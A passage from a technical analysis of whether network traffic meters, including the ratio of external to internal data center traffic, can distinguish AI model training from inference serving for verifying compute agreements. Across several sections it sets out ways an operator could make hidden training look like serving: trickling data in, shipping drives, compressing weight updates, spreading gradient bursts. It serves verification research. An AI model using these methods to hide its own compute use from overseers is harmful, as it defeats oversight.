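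Averages over a whole training run also don't show when the data arrived. The 62 terabytes of Llama 3 text would take about 21 minutes to transfer over a single 400-gigabit link. Averaged over that hour, the site would receive 17 gigabytes per second, more than twice what the same chips would send when serving with one token per message. Averaged over that day, it would receive about 0.7 gigabytes per second, five times the plain-text serving rate. The average would fall below the plain-text serving rate only if measured over a week or more.

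A verifier therefore needs readings over short periods to catch the burst and over long periods to establish the site's normal level. If the operator copied the text in a month before monitoring began, or delivered it on drives by truck, the meter would record no burst. The operator could also avoid a burst by copying the text in slowly during the run. It would take only about 86 megabits per second to keep the chips supplied, less than many home internet connections provide. A large video collection would be harder to bring in unnoticed, since 38 petabytes would occupy a 400-gigabit link for almost nine days.

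### Long prompts sent again with every request

The serving estimates so far leave out most incoming traffic. This makes little difference in ordinary chat if answers are streamed one token at a time. DeepSeek's users sent 3.6 input tokens for every output token, but at 4 bytes per input token and 200 bytes per output token, the answers would still be about 14 times as large as the prompts.

Coding agents reverse this. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one such agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, resends the entire session history with every request. In the deployment it examined, requests averaged about 480,000 tokens, or nearly 2 megabytes of text, and the agents sent 15.31 billion tokens in total while receiving 20.2 million. About a thousand deployments of that size would upload as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3 405B.

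Other records also show far more tokens going in than coming out. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Vaughan, 2026) summarizes a study of 13.5 million sessions in which the median request contained 68,000 tokens and the median answer 247. Earlier conversation made up 48% of the input, and messages to and from the agent's tools made up another 28%. Each instruction from a person typically led to between six and seven requests. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology* reports medians of 142,016 tokens in and 444 out for 393 sessions. *TokTier* (2026) recalculated totals from the records of 43 developers published with *TraceLab* (2026) and found 54.9 billion tokens in and 186.9 million out.

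| Service | Input tokens per output token | Bytes in per byte out, at 4 bytes in and 200 out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, one day in February 2025 | 3.6 | 0.07 |
| Coding sessions summarized by Vaughan (medians) | 275 | 5.5 |
| *TraceLab* records (totals) | 294 | 5.9 |
| SemiAnalysis coding sessions (medians) | 320 | 6.4 |
| *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (totals) | 758 | 15 |

At these sizes, a service receives more data than it sends once requests contain over 50 input tokens per output token. If it sends its answers as plain text, this happens once the prompts are longer than the answers. Cankaya and colleagues assume that outgoing traffic is at least of the same order as incoming traffic, and their pessimistic case has prompts 20 times as long as the answers. That seems safe for chat, but coding agents have a far higher ratio of prompt length to answer length.

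The SemiAnalysis sample is biased because it comes from the company's own staff and includes only sessions with at least 20 requests, which favors long histories. The study that Vaughan summarizes is much larger and found requests half as long, but nearly the same ratio of input to output. How much this matters at a given site depends on how much of its work comes from agents. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) states that agents now account for most commercial inference traffic. Its supporting figure, that business spending on OpenAI's agents overtook spending on ChatGPT in April 2026, measures money rather than bytes.

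The repeated text adds a lot of traffic but relatively little computing, because services cache the intermediate results from earlier requests and reuse them when the same text arrives again. In the *TraceLab* records, this cache covered about 96% of the input tokens, but the client still had to send them. If the service kept the history at the site and the client sent only what was new, uploads in those records would shrink by a factor of about 23. An operator could make that change in software, and the site would receive far less traffic while its chips did the same work.

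Suppose each of the 16,384 chips produced 100 tokens per second for coding agents with the proportions in the *TraceLab* records. The site would receive about 1.9 gigabytes per second and send out about 0.3. Every nine hours, it would receive as many bytes as the Llama 3 training text contains. A verifier looking only at incoming totals would be unlikely to notice that an operator had also copied in a text data set.

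### Hidden reasoning, batch answers and media

Some of the tokens a model produces never leave the site. Reasoning models write long intermediate steps before they answer, and a service may withhold those steps or send only a summary. If a model wrote nine hidden tokens for every visible one, a chip producing 2,000 tokens per second would send out only 200. The 16,384 chips would then send about 13 megabytes of plain text per second, almost the same as the average for staging. The nine-to-one ratio is only an illustration, and the actual ratio would vary with the model and the difficulty of the questions. A service that returned its reasoning in encrypted form would still send those bytes.

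Batch services also send few bytes for the amount of computation they do. A customer submits a large set of requests, such as documents to summarize, and collects the results later. Because the customer isn't waiting for each word, the service can send each answer in a single message. For an answer of 444 tokens, a 200-byte wrapper adds less than half a byte per token. The operator can also group requests in whatever way is most efficient. In the 2026 MLPerf results, NVIDIA lists about 9,400 tokens per second for each GB300 chip in the test without time limits, a third more than in the server test. A batch service could run its chips at their fastest while sending close to the minimum number of bytes, possibly in one burst at the end of the job.

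Pictures, sound and video usually increase traffic. A minute of speech compressed to 24 kilobits per second takes 180 kilobytes, while its transcript might take less than one kilobyte. A transcription service therefore receives hundreds of times as much data as it returns, while a service that reads text aloud returns far more than it receives.

Services that examine pictures can take in as much data as a very busy text service sends. In another of the 2026 tests that NVIDIA lists, 72 GB300 chips running a model that sorts products from an online shop's catalog answered 1,210 queries per second. If each query included one 100-kilobyte picture, 16,384 such chips would take in about 28 gigabytes per second. They would receive as much data as the Llama 3 training text contains every 38 minutes and send back little more than short labels.

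Generating video takes so much computing that the traffic is more modest. The same number of GB300 chips produced about 0.65 clips per second with the video model Wan2.2. If each clip were 5 megabytes, a site with 16,384 chips would send about 0.75 gigabytes per second. That is more than those chips would send as plain text at the server-test speed, but about a thirtieth of what they would send with one token per message.

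## The ratio of external to internal traffic as a classifier

To judge whether a site sends enough traffic to be serving users, a verifier would need to know how many chips are busy and how fast they run, and the speed alone can vary more than a thousandfold. Comparing external traffic with internal traffic avoids both questions. The external-to-internal ratio is the number of bytes that cross the site's boundary, in either direction, divided by the number that move between machines inside it over the same period. Both kinds of traffic grow with the number of tokens the site processes, so that number cancels:

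ratio = external bytes per token ÷ internal bytes per token

A site with 100,000 chips should have the same ratio of external to internal traffic as one with 1,000 if both run the same model in the same way.

The ratio also looks promising because training moves so much data internally. Scher and Thiergart estimate that each group of 128 chips in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B training run sent 810 gigabytes of gradients at every step. A group processed about 130,000 tokens per step, so it sent about 6 megabytes for each four-byte token of training text. That is about 0.6 external bytes per million internal bytes. The true figure may be closer to 0.3, because the common "ring" method of combining gradients makes each group send nearly twice the gradient's size (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, *The Life of a Token*, 2026).

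Industry rules of thumb are too coarse to provide a threshold. *AMD Instinct™ Network Traffic, Congestion Trends, and Harmonics in Scale-Out Networks* (Varble and Soundar, 2026) puts the internal share of training traffic at over 90%, which would still allow nearly one external byte for every nine internal ones. The ratio is also more expensive to measure than external traffic alone, because the verifier needs meters on the internal network too. Cankaya estimates that taps there cost at least 20 times as much as taps at the edge of the site.

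### Where internal traffic begins

The ratio of external to internal traffic can change by a factor of tens of thousands depending on which internal links the verifier counts. The chips in one server, usually eight, exchange data over very fast links. Some newer systems, such as NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 with its 72 chips, extend these links across a whole rack. Slower cables and switches connect the servers or racks to one another.

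For a small model, the ratio depends heavily on whether the verifier counts traffic inside servers. When several chips share a model by each holding a slice of every layer, they have to add up their partial results twice per layer. *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (Xu, Kandadi Suresh et al., 2025) derives a formula for this traffic and checks it against recordings of Llama models on H100 chips. For Llama 3.1 8B on four chips, the formula gives about 0.8 megabytes sent per chip for each token, or 3.2 megabytes in total, all of it inside one server. With 4 to 200 external bytes per token, the ratio of external to internal traffic is between about 1 and 60 per million. If the verifier counts only traffic between servers, the internal traffic is little more than the users' text travelling to and from the gateway, and the ratio approaches one.

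Measuring the traffic inside servers would not help much, because training uses the same method. Avesani and colleagues count two of these exchanges per layer when the model processes text and two more when it works backward through the layers to compute the gradient. Training the small model on the same four chips would therefore move about 6.4 megabytes per token. Scher and Thiergart doubt that traffic within servers is useful for telling training from serving, since both benefit from fast links between nearby chips. This traffic is also hard to measure because network switches can't detect traffic that stays inside a machine, as Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMPrism*.

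Traffic between racks distinguishes serving from training much better, provided that each copy of the served model fits in one rack. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which occupy 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight. A rack of 72 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each can easily hold them. The only traffic between racks would then be users' text, some monitoring data and an occasional new copy of the weights. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens per second and the rack reloads the weights from storage once a day, reloading adds about 54 bytes of traffic per token. The ratio of external traffic to traffic between racks is then between about 0.07 and 0.8, or 70,000 to 800,000 per million, which is at least 100,000 times the figure for Meta's training run.

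The ratio depends as much on the outer boundary as on the inner one. Avesani and colleagues count traffic between the training cluster and its storage as external. Under that definition, if Meta's chips had each saved a 4-gigabyte checkpoint every hour, the ratio would have been about 1,000 per million instead of 0.6. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) reports that large training jobs sometimes extend across several buildings, so drawing the boundary around one building can cause a similar error. If one copy of the Llama gradient crossed between buildings at every step, it would add 130 gigabytes of external traffic per second, about 20 times what 16,384 chips would send if each served 2,000 tokens per second with one token per message.

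### A large model spread over many servers

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, a common type of large model. Most of its layers (58) contain 256 sub-networks each, called experts. In each of these layers, a component called the router picks eight experts to process each token.

Operators often place the experts on different chips. The chip handling a token then sends the token's current state, a list of 7,168 numbers, to the chips that hold the chosen experts, and each expert's result goes back as a list of the same length. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) counts 116 of these operations each time the model processes a batch, one out and one back in every layer. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, who work at DeepSeek, give the sizes as one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. If each expert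 receives its own copy, the traffic per token is

58 layers × 8 experts × 7,168 numbers × (1 + 2) bytes ≈ 10 million bytes

or about 10 megabytes.

This traffic stays inside the rack if the whole model is in one rack. But each of DeepSeek's servers had eight H800 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece, and the total of 640 gigabytes was too little to hold the model's weights. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek spread decode over 144 chips in 18 servers. In *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Inference Serving Network Fabrics*, a draft standard for testing such networks, Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues (2026) use an example with 96 chips in 12 servers. They expect large services to need several terabytes per second of internal transfers, so heavy internal traffic is not unique to training.

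With 4 to 200 external bytes per token, a service spread out in this way has a ratio of about 0.4 to 20 external bytes per million internal bytes. The same service in a single rack had a ratio of at least 70,000 per million, even though the model, the users and the answers could be identical.

Training the same model roughly doubles the internal traffic, to about 20 megabytes per token, because the backward computation sends data along the same routes again. That figure doesn't count the gradients the chips exchange. The external traffic is about 4 bytes of training text per token, so the ratio is about 0.2 per million. It would be even lower if the operator copied the text in before the meters started.

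When serving and training split the model in the same way, their internal traffic differs by only about a factor of two. Any larger difference in the ratio must come from the external bytes, mainly the packaging around streamed tokens. The ratio is about 100 times that of training for a service that sends one token per message, but only twice that of training for a service that sends plain text from the site.

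### Checking the 10-megabyte figure

For this model and these number formats, 10 megabytes is an upper bound on the traffic to and from the chosen experts, assuming that all eight are on other servers and each receives a separate copy. Some software does this, according to Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) in *Communicate the Change*, but other software sends one copy to each server and distributes it there, so the traffic depends on how many servers a token has to reach. For DeepSeek-V3 on four servers, Liu and colleagues calculate at most 5 megabytes per token, using two bytes per number in both directions. They also cite a figure for 128 chips that works out to up to 6.7 megabytes per token.

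Other assumptions would raise the figure above 10 megabytes. DeepSeek-V3 has one additional expert per layer that every token uses, and Zhao and colleagues count a ninth copy of the token's data for it, which would bring the total to about 11 megabytes. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes a DeepSeek layout in which each chip has its own copy of this shared expert, so eight is the right number there. Sending two bytes per number in both directions would raise the total for eight experts to about 13 megabytes.

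The calculation also leaves out prompts, which pass through the experts too. If a service processed 3.6 input tokens afresh for every output token, DeepSeek's proportion, it would move about 46 megabytes internally and between 18 and 214 bytes externally for each output token. The lower end of the ratio's range would stay at about 0.4 per million, but the upper end would fall from 20 to about 5.

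Most of the text that coding agents resend is already in the cache, so it raises the ratio by adding external bytes without passing through the experts again. With the proportions in the *TraceLab* records, the ratio would be around 10 per million whether the answers were sent as plain text or one token per message.

Many services also run prefill and decode on separate chips, so they must copy the stored results for each prompt from one group to the other. Zhao and colleagues put these results at about 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3, which adds little to 10 megabytes. For a more conventional model with 70 billion weights, Calabria and colleagues expect about 0.33 megabytes per prompt token. If each group of chips otherwise kept its traffic inside its own rack, this copying would account for nearly all traffic between racks. With DeepSeek's proportion of prompts to answers, the ratio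 would be between about 15 and 180 per million, thousands of times lower than if one rack did both prefill and decode.

### How far serving and training overlap

The table summarizes these cases. Its figures are for traffic between servers unless racks or groups of chips are specified, and the figures for serving sites are based on output tokens.

| Site | External bytes per token | Internal bytes per token | External bytes per million internal bytes |
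|---|---|---|---|
| Serving DeepSeek-V3 within one rack, between racks | 4–200 | 58–254 | 70,000–800,000 |
| Serving a 70-billion-weight model, prefill and decode in separate racks | 18–214 | 1.2 MB | 15–180 |
| Serving DeepSeek-V3 across servers, answers only | 4–200 | 10 MB | 0.4–20 |
| Serving DeepSeek-V3 across servers, prompts included | 18–214 | 46 MB | 0.4–5 |
| Training DeepSeek-V3, one copy per expert | 4 | 20 MB | 0.2 |
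| Training DeepSeek-V3, one copy per server | 4 | 7.5 MB | 0.5 |
| Training Llama 3.1 405B, between groups of 128 chips | 4 | 6 MB | 0.6 |
| Training a model with 8 billion weights | 4 | 0.12 MB | 30 |

The classes overlap even though every operator in the table is honest. A training run that sends one copy of each token's state to each of three other servers moves 7.5 megabytes per token and has a ratio of 0.5 per million. That is slightly higher than the 0.4 per million of a plain-text service that sends a copy to each expert. The layout is realistic, since the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training the model with its experts spread over eight servers.

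The last row is a harder case for the verifier. A model with 8 billion weights has a gradient of only 16 gigabytes. If each server processed 130,000 tokens between exchanges, as the groups in Meta's run did, it would send about 0.12 megabytes per token. The ratio would then be about 30 per million, which is above the range for serving DeepSeek-V3 across servers. An operator could double the ratio by processing twice as much text between exchanges.

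Where the ranges are close together, routine administrative traffic could make training look like serving. If 16,384 chips trained DeepSeek-V3 at the speed Meta's chips achieved, 400 trillion operations per second each, they would process about 26 million tokens per second. At 4 bytes per token, the training text would arrive at about 105 megabytes per second. Another 105 megabytes per second of backups, software updates and monitoring data would double the ratio from 0.2 to 0.4 per million, the bottom of the serving range. That extra traffic would fit on a one-gigabit connection.

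A very high ratio of external traffic to traffic between racks is more informative. At 100,000 per million, the racks exchange so little data that they are almost certainly not training one large model together by ordinary methods. Each rack could still be training a small model by itself, because that also produces hardly any traffic between racks.

The ratio could also help detect training at a site that mostly serves users. Suppose nine tenths of 16,384 chips serve DeepSeek-V3 in separate racks with one token per message, while the rest train a model the way Meta trained Llama. External traffic would be only a tenth lower than if all the chips served users. But the training chips would generate about 1.7 terabytes of internal traffic per second, so the ratio would fall from about 800,000 to 3,500 per million. A verifier who had watched the site for months would notice the change, though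 it could also mean that the operator had started serving a larger model across several racks.

Hardware and software trends move the ratio in different directions. Operators have a reason to keep a model inside one rack as links within a rack get faster. In an idealized calculation, Zhao and colleagues find that communication between servers limits DeepSeek-V3 to about 67 tokens per second for each user, compared with about 1,200 in an NVL72 rack. Models too large for one rack would move the traffic back onto the network between racks. Software can change the ratio as well. Liu and colleagues retrained a smaller mixture-of-experts model to send compressed changes instead of full lists of numbers. This cut traffic between servers by 58%, which would more than double the ratio, but it lowered average benchmark scores by 3.8 percentage points.

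### Thresholds, errors and base rates

The verifier would choose a threshold and classify a site as serving if its ratio is higher. A serving site below the threshold is a false alarm, and a training site above it is a miss. Raising the threshold produces fewer misses but more false alarms. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* suggests that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms than a cloud company that doesn't want to accuse its customers.

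A single accuracy figure doesn't show how a classifier trades false alarms against missed detections. In their simulations of power readings, Kimpson and colleagues fix the false-alarm rate at 1% and measure how much training their method catches. When the operator isn't hiding anything, the method comes within 0.04 of the best result that any method could achieve at that false-alarm rate.

The best possible method relies on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a given result at a serving site divided by its probability at a training site. As an illustration, suppose that 95% of serving sites and 5% of training sites pass the traffic test. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 95 ÷ 5, or 19. The verifier multiplies the odds from before the test by this number:

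odds of serving after the test = odds of serving before the test × likelihood ratio

If serving and training were equally likely before the test, a pass raises the probability of serving to 95% (odds of 19 to 1). If other evidence had put that probability at only 10%, a pass would raise it to 68%, leaving a 32% chance that the site is training.

The base rate, meaning the share of tested sites that are training, matters even more when a site fails. Suppose a verifier tests 1,000 sites that all claim to be serving models, but ten are training. About 50 of the 990 honest sites would fail, along with nine or ten of the training sites. Roughly five out of six failures would be false alarms, so a failed test would be reason to inspect a site but not to accuse its operator.

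The same arithmetic applies to classifiers that use other signals. The classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* detected 98.9% of undisguised training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training, a likelihood ratio of about 32. Its flags were correct 97% of the time, but training runs made up well over half of the data set. If only one workload in 100 were training, the same error rates would make its flags correct about 25% of the time.

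The traffic ratio's error rates would depend on how operators arrange their models. The illustrative figures might be realistic if 95% of serving sites kept each model inside one rack and nearly all training sites spread theirs over many. But if some services used many racks and some training runs were small, so that 70% of serving sites and 30% of training sites passed, the likelihood ratio would be only 2.3. A pass would then raise a prior probability of 50% to 70%.

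In the table, training a small model gives a higher ratio than serving DeepSeek-V3 across servers. A higher ratio therefore doesn't always make serving more likely, and a single threshold may not be the best rule. A verifier who knew the model's size and layout could compare the measured ratio with the values expected for that design, but would first have to check the operator's claims about the model.

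Passing the test a second time would multiply the odds by another 19 only if the errors on the two occasions were independent. They mostly wouldn't be, because an honest service with its experts spread over 18 servers would have a low ratio every day. Longer measurements would smooth out bursts, such as the arrival of training data, but would not correct an error caused by the site's design. All these rates also assume that operators don't try to influence the test.

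### Evidence from working sites

No published field test appears to have measured the external-to-internal ratio, so its actual error rates are unknown. Reliably classifying workloads from the data that cloud companies already collect is an unsolved problem, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). Researchers have since tested other signals on real chips. For example, Gargiulo and Kulp detected 94% to 100% of undisguised training in their electrical recordings.

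The closest field evidence on network traffic comes from *LLMPrism*, a system for finding faults in training jobs. Since October 2024, Jiang and colleagues have run it on a large platform where hundreds of users and partner organizations train models. The system uses records from the network switches that show which machines exchanged data, when and how much. It groups chips that exchange data into clusters, then merges clusters that occupy the same set of servers. Jiang and colleagues report that, with one minute of records, it correctly identified every training job and how each job divided its work among the chips.

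But the platform is for training, so *LLMPrism* only had to separate one training job from another. Chips that serve a mixture-of-experts model across many servers also exchange data constantly, and it might group them into a cluster too. Its later stages rely on timing, because training traffic repeats in a regular cycle, with an exchange of gradients at the end of each training step. A verifier with access to such detailed internal records could probably learn more about the site's work from this timing than from the total number of bytes.

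A proper field test of the ratio would need to measure external and internal traffic at the same time, at sites whose work the researchers already knew. It would have to include services spread over many servers and training runs for small models, since the ratio is most likely to misclassify those.

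## Serving without outside users, and training with outside traffic

Even with perfect meters, volume and ratio tests would misclassify some sites with honest operators. A developer can keep its chips busy running models for its own use, with almost no requests from outside the company. A training run can depend on other sites or the live web, so large amounts of data cross the site's boundary throughout the run.

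### How much computing developers use for themselves

Internal use is more than a minor exception, because leading developers don't spend most of their computing on customers. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had a computing bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development (R&D), and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. For 2025, Epoch AI, a research group, puts the company's spending at $4.1 billion on R&D computing and about $2.7 billion on inference. Epoch derived the inference figure indirectly, from a reported profit margin.

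OpenAI's figures are similar. Epoch AI reports that the company spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024 and puts its R&D computing at about $5 billion that year, with $9 billion projected for 2025. TechSpot gives 2025 totals from OpenAI's accounts of $19.18 billion for R&D and $7.5 billion for the cost of revenue, but those totals cover more than computing. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

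R&D includes more than training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the runs that produced released models accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, the latter two both smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

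If Anthropic spent two thirds of its computing budget on R&D and divided that portion in similar proportions, final training runs would take roughly 6% to 15% of the total budget, and more than half would go to neither serving nor final runs. Some of that share would be smaller training runs, but the published figures don't show how much. The figures are also in dollars rather than operations. Denain and Wu point out that research jobs tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so a dollar spent on research probably buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run.

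A company's overall split between research and serving may not match the split at any one site, since a developer can do its research in one building and serve customers from another. Developers may also use sites they don't own. SpaceX, for example, rents some of its data center capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Google. To the operator, a tenant that uses the chips only for research is still an outside customer.

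### Inference that stays inside the site

Coding is the best-known internal use. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an investor note, states that Anthropic merges more than 80% of its production code through Claude. Internal use will probably expand into research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, and he considers that plan the core of its business strategy.

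The traffic recorded by a boundary meter depends on where the coding agent runs. At the request sizes in Vaughan's summary, an agent on an engineer's off-site laptop sends about 1.8 megabytes into the site for each instruction, as a customer's agent would. If the agent runs on a machine next to the AI chips, its requests travel over the internal network, and only the instruction and the finished code change cross the boundary, perhaps 4 kilobytes in total. External traffic falls more than 400-fold while the chips do the same work. The ratio of external to internal traffic also falls, to about 2,300 external bytes per million internal ones, because the repeated text now counts as internal traffic.

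Synthetic data, text that a model writes for use in training, leaves even less trace. If 16,384 chips each produced 2,000 tokens per second, they would need about five and a half days to write as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3. The operator could save all of it to storage in the same building, and the meter would record almost nothing. If the training happens elsewhere, the operator has to send the text out of the building. Sending it as the chips write it would produce 0.13 gigabytes of traffic per second, the same as a service that sends its answers as plain text. The operator could also wait until the end and send all 62 terabytes as a bulk copy.

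Synthetic data can also come from another company's model. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens, the collection would be about 100 gigabytes, or 0.2% of the Llama 3 text. This was real customer traffic at the sites that ran Claude, so any traffic test would correctly have counted it as serving, even though MiniMax was using it to collect training data.

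Evaluations can also run without outside users. A developer may test a new model on many thousands of questions, which can sit in local storage, so thousands of chips might work for hours while only a table of scores leaves the building. An agreement could even require this work. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that developers must test future frontier models for how much they increase access to weapons of mass destruction. During those tests, a meter at the site's boundary would record almost no traffic, and a verifier who relied on it might suspect hidden training. If outside evaluators ran the tests over the internet, the same work would look like serving.

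Bulk document processing produces one burst of traffic and then very little. Suppose a company copies in 10 terabytes of its own records for a model to label, which would take less than four minutes over a 400-gigabit link. 16,384 chips would then need about 11 hours to read the documents at the average rate at which DeepSeek's service took in prompts. Hourly readings would show the burst in the first hour and almost no traffic in the next ten. If the records were already in the site's storage, there would be little traffic in the first hour either.

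### Training that crosses the boundary

Developers may spread one training run over several sites because a single data center can grow only so far, rules restrict where data can be kept, and modern models are large. Teixeira, a Cisco employee, gives these reasons in *AI as a New Traffic Type*, a post for network operators. She recommends at least 400 gigabits per second of dedicated capacity between sites, with delays as low as 200 microseconds. These are a vendor's planning figures, not measurements of a real run.

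Meta's Llama 3.1 405B training run would have needed more than that if Meta had split it between two sites without changing the method. The sites would have had to exchange 810-gigabyte gradients every 6.2 seconds. A 400-gigabit link takes about 16 seconds to carry one, so they would have needed three such links in each direction. Smaller models need less, but their gradients are still large. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives a gradient size of 128 gigabytes for a model with 32 billion weights, at four bytes per value.

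Both simple tests would misclassify this run. Each of the two sites would exchange about 260 gigabytes per second with the outside, counting both directions, which is far more than a text service would. In each step, the 64 groups of 128 chips at each site would send about 52 terabytes internally, and the site would exchange 1.6 terabytes externally. The ratio would be about 31,000 external bytes per million internal bytes, compared with 0.6 for the single-site run.

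Gradient traffic is easier to recognize by its pattern than by its total volume. Nearly equal amounts arrive and leave, in bursts a few seconds apart, and the other end is always the same partner site. Customers don't produce traffic like that, although an operator could blur the bursts by spreading each exchange over the whole training step. A verifier with access to both sites could also treat them as one, so that the gradients sent between them count as internal traffic.

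Drawing a single boundary is harder when the sites belong to different owners. Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues (2025), in *Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic*, expect service providers to cooperate across data centers to train, specialize and serve models, partly because some of the data is private. Teixeira describes one form of this, federated training, in which each participant trains on its own data and shares only the model updates. The volume of these exchanges grows with model size, the number of participants and how often they share. Some methods let participants share much less often, which matters most for proposals to cap bandwidth.

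An operator that trains a model at one site may also back up checkpoints at a second. If each of 16,384 chips sent a 4-gigabyte checkpoint every hour, outgoing traffic would average 18 gigabytes per second, nearly three times what the chips would send while serving with one token per message. With 1 megabyte per chip, the bottom of Meta's range, the average would be less than 5 megabytes per second.

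Some developers also keep collecting data while they train. Teixeira lists this collection, which keeps the training data fresh, among the demands on outside links. She expects operators to move the data in batches, with peaks 5 to 10 times the average load. For example, a site that fetched a billion web pages a day at 100 kilobytes each would take in about 1.2 gigabytes per second. A coding service takes in data at similar rates, so total incoming traffic doesn't distinguish it from a site collecting training data.

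A flow recorder might distinguish user traffic from web page collection by recording which side opens each connection. Users connect to a service from outside, while a program that collects web pages connects outward from the data center, sends a short request and gets a long reply. But many genuine services also make outward connections like these, because chatbots and agents fetch web pages for their users.

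This overlap is even greater for agents that developers train on live websites. An agent in training opens a page, decides what to click or type, sends that action and receives the next page. A commercial agent that books a table for a customer does the same. If 10,000 agents in training each loaded a 2-megabyte page every 20 seconds, the data center would receive about 1 gigabyte per second from a great many websites, and the sessions would look as varied as those of a public service. Agents in training have no customers requesting the work, but a gateway may hide a commercial service's customers anyway. Developers can eliminate this traffic by training agents on copies of websites inside the data center.

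### Reinforcement learning with remote generation

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a scoring method rates the attempts, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, while updating the weights is training. Because the two jobs suit different arrangements of chips, many developers run them on separate machines, which may be in different data centers. One cycle then goes as follows:

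1. The training site sends the current weights to the generating site.
2. The generating site runs the model on a batch of tasks and records its answers.
3. A program scores the answers, and the generating site sends answers and scores to the training site.
4. The training site uses them to compute new weights.
5. The training site sends the new weights, and the next cycle begins.

In some systems the generating site starts on new tasks before the latest weights arrive, so that its chips don't have to wait.

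The generating site does the same work as a site that serves customers, except that its answers go to a trainer. It may also serve customers. *TensorHub* (2026) describes remote generation as a way to use spare inference capacity in another data center, and *AReaL-DTE* (2026) mentions a system named ROSE that borrows chips from a running service for this purpose. At such a site, answers for customers and for the trainer would leave through the same links.

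*TensorHub* reports a test of this arrangement with a model of 9 billion weights. Sixteen chips in one data center trained the model, and eight chips in another generated answers with four copies of it. At two bytes per weight, each copy takes up 18 gigabytes. In the baseline, all four copies crossed the link between the data centers, which added up to 72 gigabytes per step. Each generating chip waited 7.8 seconds for its weights, and each step took 68 seconds. With the new system, copies that had already arrived could supply the others over the fast local network in as little as 0.45 seconds. If only one copy crossed the link, the traffic fell to 18 gigabytes per step. Each step took 60 seconds.

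Receiving 18 gigabytes over a 60-second step averages 0.3 gigabytes per second for just eight chips. If those chips served customers at 2,000 tokens per second each, with one token per message, they would send about 3 megabytes per second. The weight traffic is therefore almost a hundred times even a generous estimate of customer traffic. It also flows into the site, whereas most of a chat service's traffic flows out, so a verifier would be very unlikely to mistake this small generating site for a chatbot.

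Compression makes the mistake much easier to make. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes a method that sends only the weights that an update has changed. It reduced the data by a factor of 32 to 54 across models of several sizes, and by up to about 100 with further compression. The generating machines still ended up with exactly the same weights as they would have after a full transfer. If the largest reduction applied to the 9-billion-weight model, the incoming updates would average 3 megabytes per second, about as much as the eight chips would send to customers.

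The site's size has a similar effect, because text traffic grows with the number of generating chips, while the weights need to enter the site only once per update. Suppose 16,384 chips generate answers with a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 and receive new weights every ten minutes. They would send 0.13 gigabytes of plain text per second. Full copies of the weights would add 1.1 gigabytes per second of incoming traffic, but compressing them a hundredfold would reduce that to 11 megabytes per second. The site's external traffic would then be within 10% of what a plain-text service sends.

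Internal traffic is still a clue in this example. Every rack needs the new weights, so sending full copies every ten minutes moves about 8 kilobytes between racks for each token generated. The ratio would be about 5,000 per million, well below the 70,000 or more of a service that reloads its weights once a day. With compressed updates throughout, the ratio would rise back to about 50,000.

The training site at the other end receives answers and sends out weights. If it trained the same large model and kept pace with the generating site, sending full copies of the weights would raise its ratio from 0.2 to about 2 per million, which is within the range for serving a model spread over many servers.

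A verifier who can see individual flows might look for large transfers of similar size that arrive at regular intervals from one partner. Some designs weaken this sign. In *RLBoost* (2025), each generating machine fetches the latest weights when it is ready, so the transfers spread out over time. The weights also travel over the slower network that handles outside connections, even if the training and generating machines are in one building, so a meter around the generating machines alone would count them as external traffic. A single partner is also weak evidence, since an honest serving site may receive all its requests from one gateway. In *AuroraRL* (2026), a central trainer sends updates to generating machines at sites in several regions, and each site would appear to have one distant customer.

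### What an agreement would count as training

Whether a verdict is an error depends on what the agreement restricts. Baker and colleagues distinguish verifying a technical rule, such as a limit on the operations used to train a model, from judging whether the rule achieves its purpose. Even the technical rule needs a definition of which operations count.

Under a narrow definition, only computing that changes a model's weights is training. Generating synthetic data, running evaluations and generating answers for reinforcement learning are then all inference. A verifier who classified a remote generating site as serving would be right that it did no training, even though it had no customers. This definition could exempt a large part of a training run. If the trainer uses every answer once, generation accounts for about a quarter of the operations, because training on a token takes about three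 times as much computing as generating it. If the trainer keeps only one answer in four, generation accounts for more than half. In the *TensorHub* test, generation used a third of the chips.

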